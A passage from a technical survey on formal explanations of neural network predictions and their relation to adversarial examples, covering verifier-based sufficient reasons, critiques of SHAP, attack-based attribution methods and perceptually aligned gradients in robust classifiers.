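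In their example, suppose that the absolute changes may add up to at most 1 (the $L_1$ norm). Lowering $x_1$ below 0.5 still changes the label, because $4x_1$ is then less than 2. With $x_1$ held at 1, the sum $x_2 + x_3$ can reach only 3, which is too little to exceed 4. Feature 1 is now both the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive explanation. Other limits give other answers:

| Limit on the change | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
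|---|---|---|
| None | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| $L_1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ | {1} | {1} |
| $L_1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | none | the empty set |
| $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 2.5$ | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

In the fourth row, each feature may move by 1.5. Neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ can change the label alone, but together they can, by reaching a sum of 5. By the duality, a sufficient reason must therefore include feature 1 and one of the other two. Huang and Marques-Silva write that the number of sufficient reasons never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, but it falls from two to one between the last two rows. Their formal proposition still holds, because it concerns all the sets of features that can change the label, including sets with unnecessary features, and a larger $\varepsilon$ never removes a set from that collection.

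In the third row, the prediction is robust. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) point out in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that if there is no adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, there is no contrastive explanation and the only sufficient reason is the empty set.

### One robustness query per feature

The practical appeal of the distance limit is that existing robustness tools can do the work. The basic algorithm of Huang and Marques-Silva finds one sufficient reason as follows:

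1. Hold every feature at its current value.
2. Release one feature and ask the tool whether an adversarial example exists within $\varepsilon$ that leaves all the held features alone.
3. If one exists, hold that feature again. If none exists, leave it free for good.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had its turn. The features still held are a sufficient reason.

In the example above, with $\varepsilon = 1.5$ under $L_\infty$, releasing feature 1 allows an adversarial example, so the algorithm holds it again. Releasing feature 2 doesn't allow one, so feature 2 stays free. With feature 2 free, releasing feature 3 allows an adversarial example, so the algorithm holds feature 3 and returns {1, 3}. If it had tried feature 3 before feature 2, it would have returned {1, 2}.

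The held set stays sufficient throughout, because the algorithm frees a feature only after the tool has ruled out an adversarial example. At the end, freeing any feature still in the set would allow an adversarial example. This was true when the algorithm tested that feature, and every feature that was free then is still free.

The tool must be a verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. An ordinary attack such as PGD is not enough because it can miss an adversarial example, and the algorithm would then free a feature it should have held fixed. If the verifier runs out of time, the algorithm holds the feature fixed as a precaution. The final set is then still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

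Huang and Marques-Silva tested the algorithm on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five classes and 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier formal methods had handled about 20. They drew three random inputs per network and used the verifier Marabou, which they allowed 4,800 seconds per query. One explanation took from under two seconds to almost five hours. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sufficient reason was empty for 30 of the 135 inputs and contained all five features for only two. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it was empty for 63. At least one query timed out for 29 inputs at the larger distance, so their sufficient reasons may be too big. Two results for one input cannot both be right. Its sufficient reason is empty at 0.1 but has two features at 0.05, although an input with no adversarial example within 0.1 has none within 0.05 either.

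### Larger networks

Images have hundreds of features, and each one requires a query. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) stress that each query is an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. They speed up the search by merging neurons that behave alike, and they bound the resulting error so that any set of features sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. A set can be sufficient for the original but not for the reduced network, so they enlarge the reduced network in stages until the explanation stops shrinking.

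De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, used the largest network, a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units that its developers had trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a standard explanation took over seven hours per image to compute and contained 731 of the 1,024 pixels on average. The verifier had found no adversarial example for any of those pixels, and each was included because a query had timed out.

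To remedy this, they let the undecided pixels vary in later queries, which gives the search for adversarial examples more room. The time fell to under two hours, and the explanation split into 467 pixels whose release had led to an adversarial example and 266 undecided ones. This result is more informative, but it does not prove that each of the 467 pixels is necessary, because the undecided pixels could also change. The averages come from only three images.

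Boumazouza and colleagues try to free many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately is not enough, because two pixels can each be harmless alone but change the label together, like features 2 and 3 above. Their method computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score can rise above that of the predicted class. Each pixel contributes a slope multiplied by its largest harmful change, and a group of pixels can be freed if the sum of their contributions stays within the margin. These terms resemble gradient times input but bound the worst case. The method produced the first formal explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. One configuration freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image. The remaining set is provably sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

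Contrastive explanations can be large too. Izza and Marques-Silva computed them for a convolutional digit classifier, using 30 verifier processes in parallel. On average, each explanation took about 16 minutes to compute and contained 572 of the 784 pixels. For a small traffic-sign network, the first adversarial example the verifier found changed 99% of the features, while the contrastive explanation contained 130 features. The theorem guarantees that the features changed by an attack contain a contrastive explanation, but most of those changes may be unnecessary for changing the prediction.

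### The 2019 theorem

An earlier result also links explanations to adversarial examples, independently of any particular input. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva define an absolute explanation of a class as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input containing them, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees some other class. They prove that every explanation of a class conflicts with every counterexample to it, meaning that the two give different values to at least one feature. Otherwise some input would match both and need two labels.

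Their running example predicts whether a restaurant customer will wait for a table. Having "some" patrons and an estimated wait of at most 60 minutes guarantees the prediction that the customer will wait. Having any value other than "some" for patrons, together with the highest price band, guarantees the opposite prediction. The two conditions conflict because the first requires the value "some" for patrons and the second excludes it.

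The 2019 duality differs from the later theorem in two ways. A counterexample guarantees a different label whatever values the other features take, whereas a contrastive explanation only requires that some change to its features alters the label while the others keep their values. The duality itself also doesn't involve distance. Ignatiev and colleagues use distance only afterwards, to pick the counterexample nearest to a given input, and then fill in its unspecified features from that input to get an adversarial example.

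They illustrated the result with a network that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 6s. For one image of a 5, they fixed everything outside a patch of 20 black-or-white pixels. This left 20 explanations, each a single pixel with a particular colour, and one counterexample, in which all 20 pixels were white and the network classified the image as a 6.

### Limits of explanations as sets

Even a correct set may be hard to use, because a person learns little from a list of 731 pixels out of 1,024. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) acknowledges that explanations may be too large for human decision makers to take in, and that searching for the smallest ones is not computationally realistic.

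The set the algorithm returns also depends on the order in which it tests the features. For a small traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues got explanations averaging 352 pixels with one ordering and 737 with another. Boumazouza and colleagues call the problem circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. Attribution scores are one possible source for the order, but Izza and Marques-Silva found that LIME ranked many features highly that were not in the explanation and gave low scores to some that were.

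An explanation that is a set of features does not rank them. One way to rank them is to score each feature by the share of contrastive explanations that contain it. The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so Izza and Marques-Silva stopped at 100 per image. Their scores therefore depend on which 100 the algorithm found.

The guarantee also covers inputs that never occur. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ never exceeded 1.5 in practice, holding $x_1$ at 1 would fix the label for every real input in the example, yet the unlimited definition would still require all three features. Izza and Marques-Silva allow for a constraint that rules out impossible inputs, but someone has to specify it, and there is no exact formula for which grids of pixels are real photographs. A distance limit excludes remote inputs but still includes unrealistic nearby ones, such as images with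 added noise.

The distance limit also changes what a sufficient reason explains. A sufficient reason within $\varepsilon$ describes the model's sensitivity, because it identifies features that, when held fixed, rule out any nearby adversarial example. In the earlier linear example, with each feature free to move by 0.4, the sufficient reason is $x_1$ alone, although $x_2$ contributes most of the score. Where the prediction is robust, the sufficient reason is the empty set, which does not show what the model used.

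### The formal criticism of SHAP

Several researchers in formal explainability argue that SHAP scores mislead. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, by the duality, a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. An attack therefore never has to change an irrelevant feature. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can still rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, and that such cases exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

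A model with two binary features shows how this can happen. Its output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is 0 if $x_2 = 1$ and 4 if $x_2 = 0$. At the input $(1, 1)$, holding $x_1$ at 1 keeps the output at 1, so {1} is the only sufficient reason and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

To compute Shapley values, let $v(T)$ be the average output over inputs that agree with $(1, 1)$ on the features in $T$, with all inputs equally likely. The average is 1.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 0.5 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. Adding $x_1$ first lowers the average by 0.5, and adding it second raises it by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding $x_2$ first lowers the average by 1, and adding it second leaves the average unchanged, so its Shapley value is $-0.5$ even though $x_2$ is irrelevant.

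Such cases also occur beyond toy functions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports dataset inputs for which irrelevant features scored higher than relevant ones, both with exact Shapley values and with the SHAP software's estimates.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores measure how the expected output changes as features become known, and were never meant to identify sufficient reasons. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ changes the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5. The Shapley axioms require a zero score only for a feature that never changes $v(T)$. On this view, the critics have shown that two definitions of importance differ.

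The reply is fair, but the point that matters for robustness still stands. At $(1, 1)$ an attacker can succeed by changing $x_1$ but not by changing $x_2$, so anyone who used the SHAP scores to decide which feature to protect would choose the wrong one. The problem is the choice of $v$, not Shapley's averaging. If $v(T)$ is 1 when $T$ is sufficient and 0 otherwise, the same averaging gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, and every irrelevant feature of any model gets zero. But each evaluation of $v$ is then a verification query.

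## Adversarial perturbations used as explanations

Some researchers have built explanation methods from attack algorithms, although Warnecke and colleagues concluded that these algorithms cannot produce reasonable explanations. A formal contrastive explanation only lists features, while the attack-based methods also use how far and in which direction an attack moves each feature.

### The argument for reading an attack as an explanation

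Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, made the case most directly. The name stands for "explanation by minimal adversarial perturbation". They start from the fact that an input's label depends on where the input lies relative to the decision boundary, and argue as follows:

1. The minimal perturbation points directly to the nearest boundary.
2. Features that are large in the minimal perturbation must have contributed substantially to the classification.
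3. The perturbation with its signs reversed therefore gives the direction of the features' contributions.

The first premise is true by definition if distance is Euclidean. The paper supports the second premise with a thought experiment: if someone perturbed all the features equally, those that contributed most to the original label would also contribute most to the misclassification.

The second premise fails in the worked linear example, where $x_2$ contributes most to the score but the minimal perturbation changes $x_1$ most. The thought experiment also fails, because lowering both features by 0.28 reaches the boundary and $x_1$ accounts for 1.12 of the 1.4 fall in the score. The thought experiment would work if "equally" meant by the same percentage. Lowering both features by 58% also reaches the boundary, and $x_2$ then accounts for five sixths of the fall, the same as its share of the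 attribution scores, but this change is not the minimal Euclidean perturbation.

The perturbation still shows which features the score is most sensitive to on the way to the nearest boundary. This is a weaker claim, but it can be useful. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also argue that people often want an explanation because they suspect a mistake, and that a perturbation shows them what would change the result. This argument doesn't depend on feature contributions.

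EMAP trains two networks. The first imitates the model under study, which may be a black box without gradients. The second takes an input and outputs a perturbation, and its training loss favours small perturbations that flip the first network's label. After 53.5 seconds of training, EMAP produced 2,000 explanations in 0.013 seconds, while LIME took 214 seconds.

As evidence, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues compared the reversed perturbations with LIME's coefficients for a random forest. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.936 on a dataset of two interlocking crescents. It fell to 0.688 on a second dataset, which had a cluster of one class inside the other class's region. However, LIME's coefficients are also slopes here, so high similarity shows only that two measures of sensitivity agree. In the worked example, the coefficients would match the direction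 of the reversed perturbation perfectly, even though $x_2$ contributes most.

EMAP did have one advantage on the second dataset. Some of its directions in the disputed region were wrong, but the perturbations there were tiny, a sign that the boundary was close, which LIME's coefficients did not indicate.

Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a similar idea, that attacks tend to manipulate important features. Their method runs a PGD attack under an $L_2$ limit, keeps the pixels that changed most, and divides the image into segments. The segments with the highest density of these pixels form the explanation.

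To test the idea, they took images on which the attack had fooled the network and attacked them again, changing only some of the pixels. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell to 7% when they changed only the 30% of pixels that had changed most (15% at each end of the distribution), but stayed at 88% when they changed only the other 70%. So a minority of pixels accounts for most of the attack's effect. But an $L_2$ attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the test mainly confirms that changing pixels with large gradients is most effective. It does not show how much each pixel contributed to the original label.

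### Pertinent negatives and pertinent positives

An attack can come closer to an explanation if it is allowed only to add features or only to remove them. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. These missing symptoms are pertinent negatives, features whose absence is necessary for the classification. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that is sufficient by itself to give the same class.

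For a pertinent negative, the method looks for an addition $\delta$ to the image $x$ that minimises

$$c\, f(x, \delta) + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma \|x + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x + \delta)\|_2^2.$$

The first term is an attack loss, which is low when another class scores higher than the original one. The next two terms keep the addition small and sparse. The last term favours realistic results. It uses AE, an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images and which rebuilds unusual ones badly. Without the autoencoder term and the restriction to additions, this would be an ordinary adversarial attack.

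For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the digit into a 5. The network classified the image as a 3 partly because that line was missing. An ordinary heatmap of the pixels that make up the 3 would not show that the line's absence mattered.

To find a pertinent positive, the method instead looks for a small part of the image that the model still assigns to the same class when everything else is blank. This condition is weaker than the one for a sufficient reason because the method tests only blank values for the other features.

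In the worked example, zero means that a feature is absent. No pertinent negative exists, because adding to any feature can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The smallest pertinent positive keeps all of $x_1$ and just over 0.6 of $x_2$, so $x_2$ supplies more of the score than $x_1$. This restricted search ranks $x_2$ first, as Integrated Gradients does, because it tests how far the present features can raise the score from a zero baseline.

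Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by risk of fraud. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, and 86.6% of LIME's explanations. The difference between LIME and the pertinent positives is equivalent to less than two invoices. Expert acceptance shows that an explanation is plausible to someone who knows the field, but not that the network used those features.

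### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different, usually better, result. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank would have accepted the application if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example might be the same application with two invented pets added to get it accepted.

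Both can come from the same optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}\big),$$

where $d$ measures the change to the input, $d'$ measures how far the output is from the desired result $y_{\text{des}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared specific methods on models that are linear near the input. A standard counterfactual method, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, minimises $(f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda \|x' - x\|_2^2$ for a target score $s$. If $w$ is the gradient of $f$, the solution simplifies to

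$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

When the boundary is at $s = 0$ and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, this becomes the minimal $L_2$ perturbation for a linear classifier, which is also the step DeepFool takes. Pawelczyk and colleagues also show that the Carlini–Wagner attack gives the same answer with a suitable constant. They state that the equivalence occurs at a particular positive value of $\lambda$, but this appears to be a mistake, because any positive $\lambda$ leaves the counterfactual slightly short of the target.

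Many counterfactual methods use a generative model to keep the result close to real data, and some adversarial attacks use one to find natural-looking examples, so plausibility does not clearly separate the two. The counterfactual methods often also forbid changes to attributes such as age or race. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that one of these attacks and one of these counterfactual methods have the same objective when they share a generator and no attribute is protected. In their experiments, these two methods gave more similar results than the other pairs did.

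Freiesleben therefore distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label rather than by the optimisation problem. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual explanation may be classified correctly. A higher salary may really make the applicant a better risk, while invented pets don't change her ability to repay. A counterfactual explanation should also be as close as possible to the original, but an attacker can accept a larger change if it still causes a misclassification. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two procedures formally equivalent and attribute the difference to meaning. They argue that researchers need ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent to produce satisfactory explanations.

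On Freiesleben's account, nobody can tell from the model alone whether a perturbation is adversarial, because that depends on the correct label of the new input. Its value as an explanation also depends on the purpose, since an adversarial example can explain a fault in a model without giving the person affected anything to act on. Advice to invent pets is useless to an honest applicant, but the bank's engineers could learn from it that the model gives weight to something irrelevant.

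### Noise from one network, shapes from many

Image perturbations are also hard to use as explanations because people usually cannot interpret them. An attack on an ordinary network produces what looks like faint random noise. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) found that an attack on a network trained to be very robust has to add visible textures and structures that belong to a class in order to raise that class's score.

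Woods and colleagues used adversarial attacks as explanations by comparing the original image with the altered one. In one case, the network had not labelled a cat as a tabby, and an attack towards that class strengthened the cat's stripes and whiskers. They concluded that the original stripes and whiskers had too little contrast. Grad-CAM only marks a rough region, and the attacks often changed parts of the image outside it.

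The readable perturbations come with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust network classified 68.4% of clean images correctly, against 90.9% for an adversarially trained network from another group, although it withstood perturbations about twice as large. The explanations also describe the robust network, so they are of little help to someone who wants to understand an ordinary network that is already in use.

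In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) recovered recognisable shapes from the perturbations of ordinary networks. They suspected that each network's perturbation contains part of a recognisable pattern hidden by a lot of noise, and that averaging many perturbations would cancel the noise and combine the parts. They took 200 ImageNet images from 20 classes, made ten slightly noisy copies of each, and attacked every copy on 270 networks. They then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each image.

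The averaged perturbations showed the outlines of sharks, frogs and other objects in the original images. People who saw only these perturbations picked the right class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A separate network, VGG-16, classified 56% of the averaged perturbations correctly, compared with 5.5% of those from a single network. The shapes also appeared, less clearly, without the added noise.

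Untargeted attacks mostly produced a negative of the object, which lowered the contrast of its main features when added to the image. Targeted attacks added features of the new class. For example, an attack that turned a hen into a cock made the crest larger and redder.

The averaged perturbations were still effective attacks. Four test networks classified 81.8% of images correctly without perturbations, 63.3% with perturbations from a single network, and 13.2% with the averaged perturbations. Perturbing only the object's area lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, while perturbing only the background left it between 61% and 69%, even though the background was larger.

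Menn and colleagues therefore have good evidence that attacks work partly by changing features that people recognise. But the average is seriously flawed as an explanation of one network's prediction, because it shows what 270 networks have in common. Averaging removes anything peculiar to one network, whether meaningless noise or a pattern that only that network uses.

### Attribution along an adversarial path

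Some methods collect gradients along the path of an attack to avoid the fixed baseline of Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, for instance, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if its blackness matters. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) argues that a fixed baseline is arbitrary, and that an adversarial example is a better reference point because the model determines where it lies.

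Their method, AttEXplore++, extends an earlier one called AttEXplore. In a typical run, AttEXplore works as follows:

1. Start at the input and make 20 altered copies, with random changes to their frequency content.
2. Average the gradient of the loss over the copies.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Multiply each pixel's step by its average gradient and add the result to that pixel's score.
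5. Repeat from the new point, ten times in all.

AttEXplore++ replaces the gradient calculation with those used in attacks that transfer well between models. In *ABE*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generalise the procedure to any rule for choosing the next step, and argue that the scores satisfy completeness for much the same reason as those of Integrated Gradients. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) point out that completeness holds only approximately, because the steps are not infinitely small and the gradients are averages over altered copies.

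The fixed step size has a consequence for what the scores mean. If $g_i^t$ is the average gradient for pixel $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size, the pixel moves by $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i^t)$, so its total score is

$$A_i = \sum_t \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g_i^t)\, g_i^t = \eta \sum_t |g_i^t|.$$

This is a sum of saliency maps along the attack. No score can be negative, and for a linear model the scores are proportional to the absolute weights, so $x_1$ ranks first in the worked example, unlike under Integrated Gradients. Replacing the blank baseline with an adversarial example means that the scores measure how sensitive the output is to each feature rather than how much each feature contributes to it.

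The usual evidence for these methods is a pair of scores. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image, restores pixels in order of their attribution, and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers, so higher is better. The deletion score removes pixels in the same order, so lower is better. The results for one network, ResNet-50, show how much depends on the set-up:

| Test by | Insertion: Integrated Gradients | Insertion: AttEXplore | Deletion: Integrated Gradients | Deletion: AttEXplore |
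|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.112 | 0.412 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 0.145 | 0.504 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Yavari and colleagues, 2025 | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.140 | 0.107 |

AttEXplore clearly leads on insertion in all three tests, but the deletion ranking reverses in the last one. In the 2024 test, AttEXplore++ had a better insertion score but a worse deletion score than AttEXplore for all five networks. Yavari and colleagues note that scores depend on the sample of images, the starting image and other details that papers have not standardised.

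The method's lead on insertion is evidence in its favour. Insertion measures how much features contribute when they are restored to a blank input. In the worked example, the order given by Integrated Gradients would score better, because restoring $x_2$ first raises the score from −1 to 1, while restoring $x_1$ first raises it only to −0.6. But on photographs, the adversarial path finds pixels that restore the prediction sooner.

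Both groups treat deletion as secondary because networks may react strangely to images with missing pixels, but the same concern applies to insertion tests, which begin with almost all of the image missing. Insertion also requires an arbitrary baseline, which these methods were meant to avoid. In the *ABE* tests, Grad-CAM's coarse maps had the highest insertion score of all 15 methods on two of the five image networks, although Grad-CAM satisfies none of the axioms that the paper checks. On film reviews, with two text classifiers, the deletion scores were about 0.1 for Integrated Gradients but 0.48 and 0.63 for AttEXplore, so the words that AttEXplore ranked highest were much less important to the prediction than those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

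Yavari and colleagues' method, FAMPE, perturbs coarse shapes and fine details separately, and can choose the balance for each image by running a short insertion test. This raised the insertion score on all five networks, by up to 24.4% over AttEXplore. As an independent check, the researchers also measured the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On Inception-v3, the insertion score rose from 0.532 to 0.554, but this share fell from 89.4% to 87.1%. Tuning a method on insertion can evidently improve that score without making the map locate the object more accurately. The boxes also cannot show which map is more faithful, because a network may use the background.

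## Why robust classifiers have clearer gradient maps

Woods and colleagues found that attacks on a very robust network have to add recognisable textures to an image. The gradients used to create attacks also differ between robust and ordinary networks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks, but showed edges and other parts of the object's structure for adversarially trained ones, even though the researchers did nothing to the gradients except scale and clip them for display.

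Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the clearer gradient maps come from invariance. A network with a low loss under every allowed perturbation has learned to ignore those perturbations. People ignore them too, so robust networks should be closer to human vision. This argument makes the result plausible but doesn't explain why a gradient should look like the object. Tsipras and colleagues also described their experiments as "only exploratory". The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* cautioned that claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualisations and lacked a rigorous definition.

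Randomised smoothing, like adversarial training, gives classifiers clearer gradient maps, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*. They coined the term perceptually aligned gradients for input gradients that show structure a person recognises as belonging to the class. They took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs and changed an image step by step to raise the score of a target class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The final images looked like the target class, while the same procedure on an ordinary network only made the image grainy. The procedure tended to produce one coherent object when the noise level was high, but scattered parts of the object across the image when it was low.

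Following a gradient for many steps is a different test from looking at a single gradient map. But SmoothGrad maps, which are gradients of a smoothed network, also look cleaner than raw gradient maps. Kaur and colleagues did not establish what causes the effect.

### Alignment in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. They defined the alignment of an input $x$ as the size of its inner product with the input gradient, divided by the gradient's length:

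$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}.$$

This equals the length of $x$ multiplied by $|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. It is largest when the map is a scaled copy of the image or of its negative.

For a two-class linear classifier without a bias, $S(x) = w \cdot x$, the distance to the decision boundary is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_2$. The gradient is $w$, so this distance equals the alignment.

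In the input $(1, 0)$, the second feature is absent. With weights $(1, 0)$, the distance and the alignment are both 1, and the gradient map is identical to the input. With weights $(1, 3)$, both fall to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The gradient map is now largest at the absent feature, and an attacker would mainly change that feature too, because the minimal perturbation is $(-0.1, -0.3)$. Without a bias, a linear classifier can be robust at an input only if its gradient resembles that input.

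A bias $b$ weakens this link. The distance becomes $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$, which satisfies

$$\text{distance} \;\leq\; \alpha(x) + \frac{|b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Adding a bias of 5 to the classifier with weights $(1, 3)$ raises its score at $(1, 0)$ from 1 to 6 and its distance to the decision boundary to 1.90. The map and its alignment of 0.32 stay the same. This prediction is now more robust than that of the classifier with weights $(1, 0)$, even though the map's largest value is still on the second feature, which is 0 in this input.

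### The bound for ReLU networks

A deep network has several classes and curved boundaries, so Etmann and colleagues work with a linearised distance. Let $c$ be the predicted class, and let $r$ be the rival class whose boundary is nearest when the network is replaced with its linear approximation at $x$. The linearised distance is

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{S_c(x) - S_r(x)}{\|\nabla S_c(x) - \nabla S_r(x)\|_2},$$

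which is also the length of DeepFool's first step.

They then prove that every class score of a ReLU network splits into two parts:

$$S_c(x) = x \cdot \nabla S_c(x) + \beta_c(x).$$

The term $\beta_c(x)$ multiplies each bias in the network by the derivative of the score with respect to that bias, and adds up the results. It is constant within each region where the network is linear. If the network has no biases, $\beta_c$ is zero.

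Write $g$ for the gradient of the predicted class's score, $g^\dagger$ for the gradient of the gap $S_c - S_r$, and $\beta^\dagger$ for $\beta_c - \beta_r$. Let $u$ and $u^\dagger$ be $g$ and $g^\dagger$ scaled to length one. The bound takes two steps:

1. The gap is $x \cdot g^\dagger + \beta^\dagger$. Dividing by the length of $g^\dagger$ shows that $\tilde\rho(x)$ is at most $|x \cdot u^\dagger| + |\beta^\dagger| / \|g^\dagger\|_2$.
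2. Replacing $u^\dagger$ with $u$ turns $|x \cdot u^\dagger|$ into the alignment $|x \cdot u|$ and introduces an error of at most $\|x\|_2 \|u^\dagger - u\|_2$.

The result is

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\leq\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|_2\, \|u^\dagger - u\|_2 + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}.$$

The middle term arises because a saliency map usually shows the gradient of one class score, while the boundary depends on the difference between two scores. The term disappears when both gradients point the same way. The last term is the part of the distance that can come from biases, as in the linear example. The formula does not include the error from linearisation, because the theorem bounds the linearised distance rather than the true one. The researchers compared the linearised distance with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and saw a high correlation on both MNIST and ImageNet.

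If a prediction is robust, a term on the right-hand side of the inequality must be large, but it need not be the alignment. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that the right-hand side can be much larger than the distance when the image and the map are almost at right angles. They use the inequality mainly to identify what can make robustness and alignment differ.

### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

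They added the penalty $\lambda \|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$ to the training loss, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. They trained 16 MNIST networks and seven ImageNet networks, varying $\lambda$ to get different degrees of robustness, then attacked 1,000 images per network.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Median alignment as median robustness rises | Rises, then levels off | Rises throughout |
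| Size of $x \cdot g^\dagger$ relative to the score gap | Close to 100% up to a median distance of about 2.4, then below 50% | Rises from about 40% to almost 100% |
| Robustness and alignment of single images | Highly correlated | No visible correlation |

The second row shows why alignment levelled off on MNIST. Up to a median distance of about 2.4, the networks behaved almost as if they had no biases, so robustness and alignment rose together. Beyond that, the bias terms accounted for much of the score gap, and robustness could increase without more alignment.

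On ImageNet, the stronger penalty seems to have made the networks both more robust and more linear. Etmann and colleagues conclude that both changes may have increased alignment. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it used only one method of making networks robust.

Within one network, ImageNet photographs far from the decision boundary were no more likely to have aligned gradient maps than those close to it. The signed inner product of image and gradient had a median of about zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as with it. The median alignment therefore measures only how widely these products spread around zero. These results limit what the theory explains, and they only weakly support the idea that an object appears in the map because the network's prediction for that image is robust.

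Alignment also depends on how the image is encoded. Suppose the classifier with weights $(1, 3)$ receives $1 - x_2$ instead of $x_2$, as it would if one channel were inverted. The input $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, the weights become $(1, -3)$, and the bias becomes 3. The classifier makes the same predictions and the distance is still 0.32, but the alignment doubles to 0.63.

Low alignment doesn't always indicate a bad map, either. With the original encoding and weights $(1, -3)$, the absence of the second feature supports the label, just as a missing line made a digit a 3 in the study by Dhurandhar and colleagues. The map correctly gives that feature a large value, yet the alignment is only 0.32. Etmann and colleagues make the same point about the black areas of MNIST images and warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

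### Gradients along the data manifold

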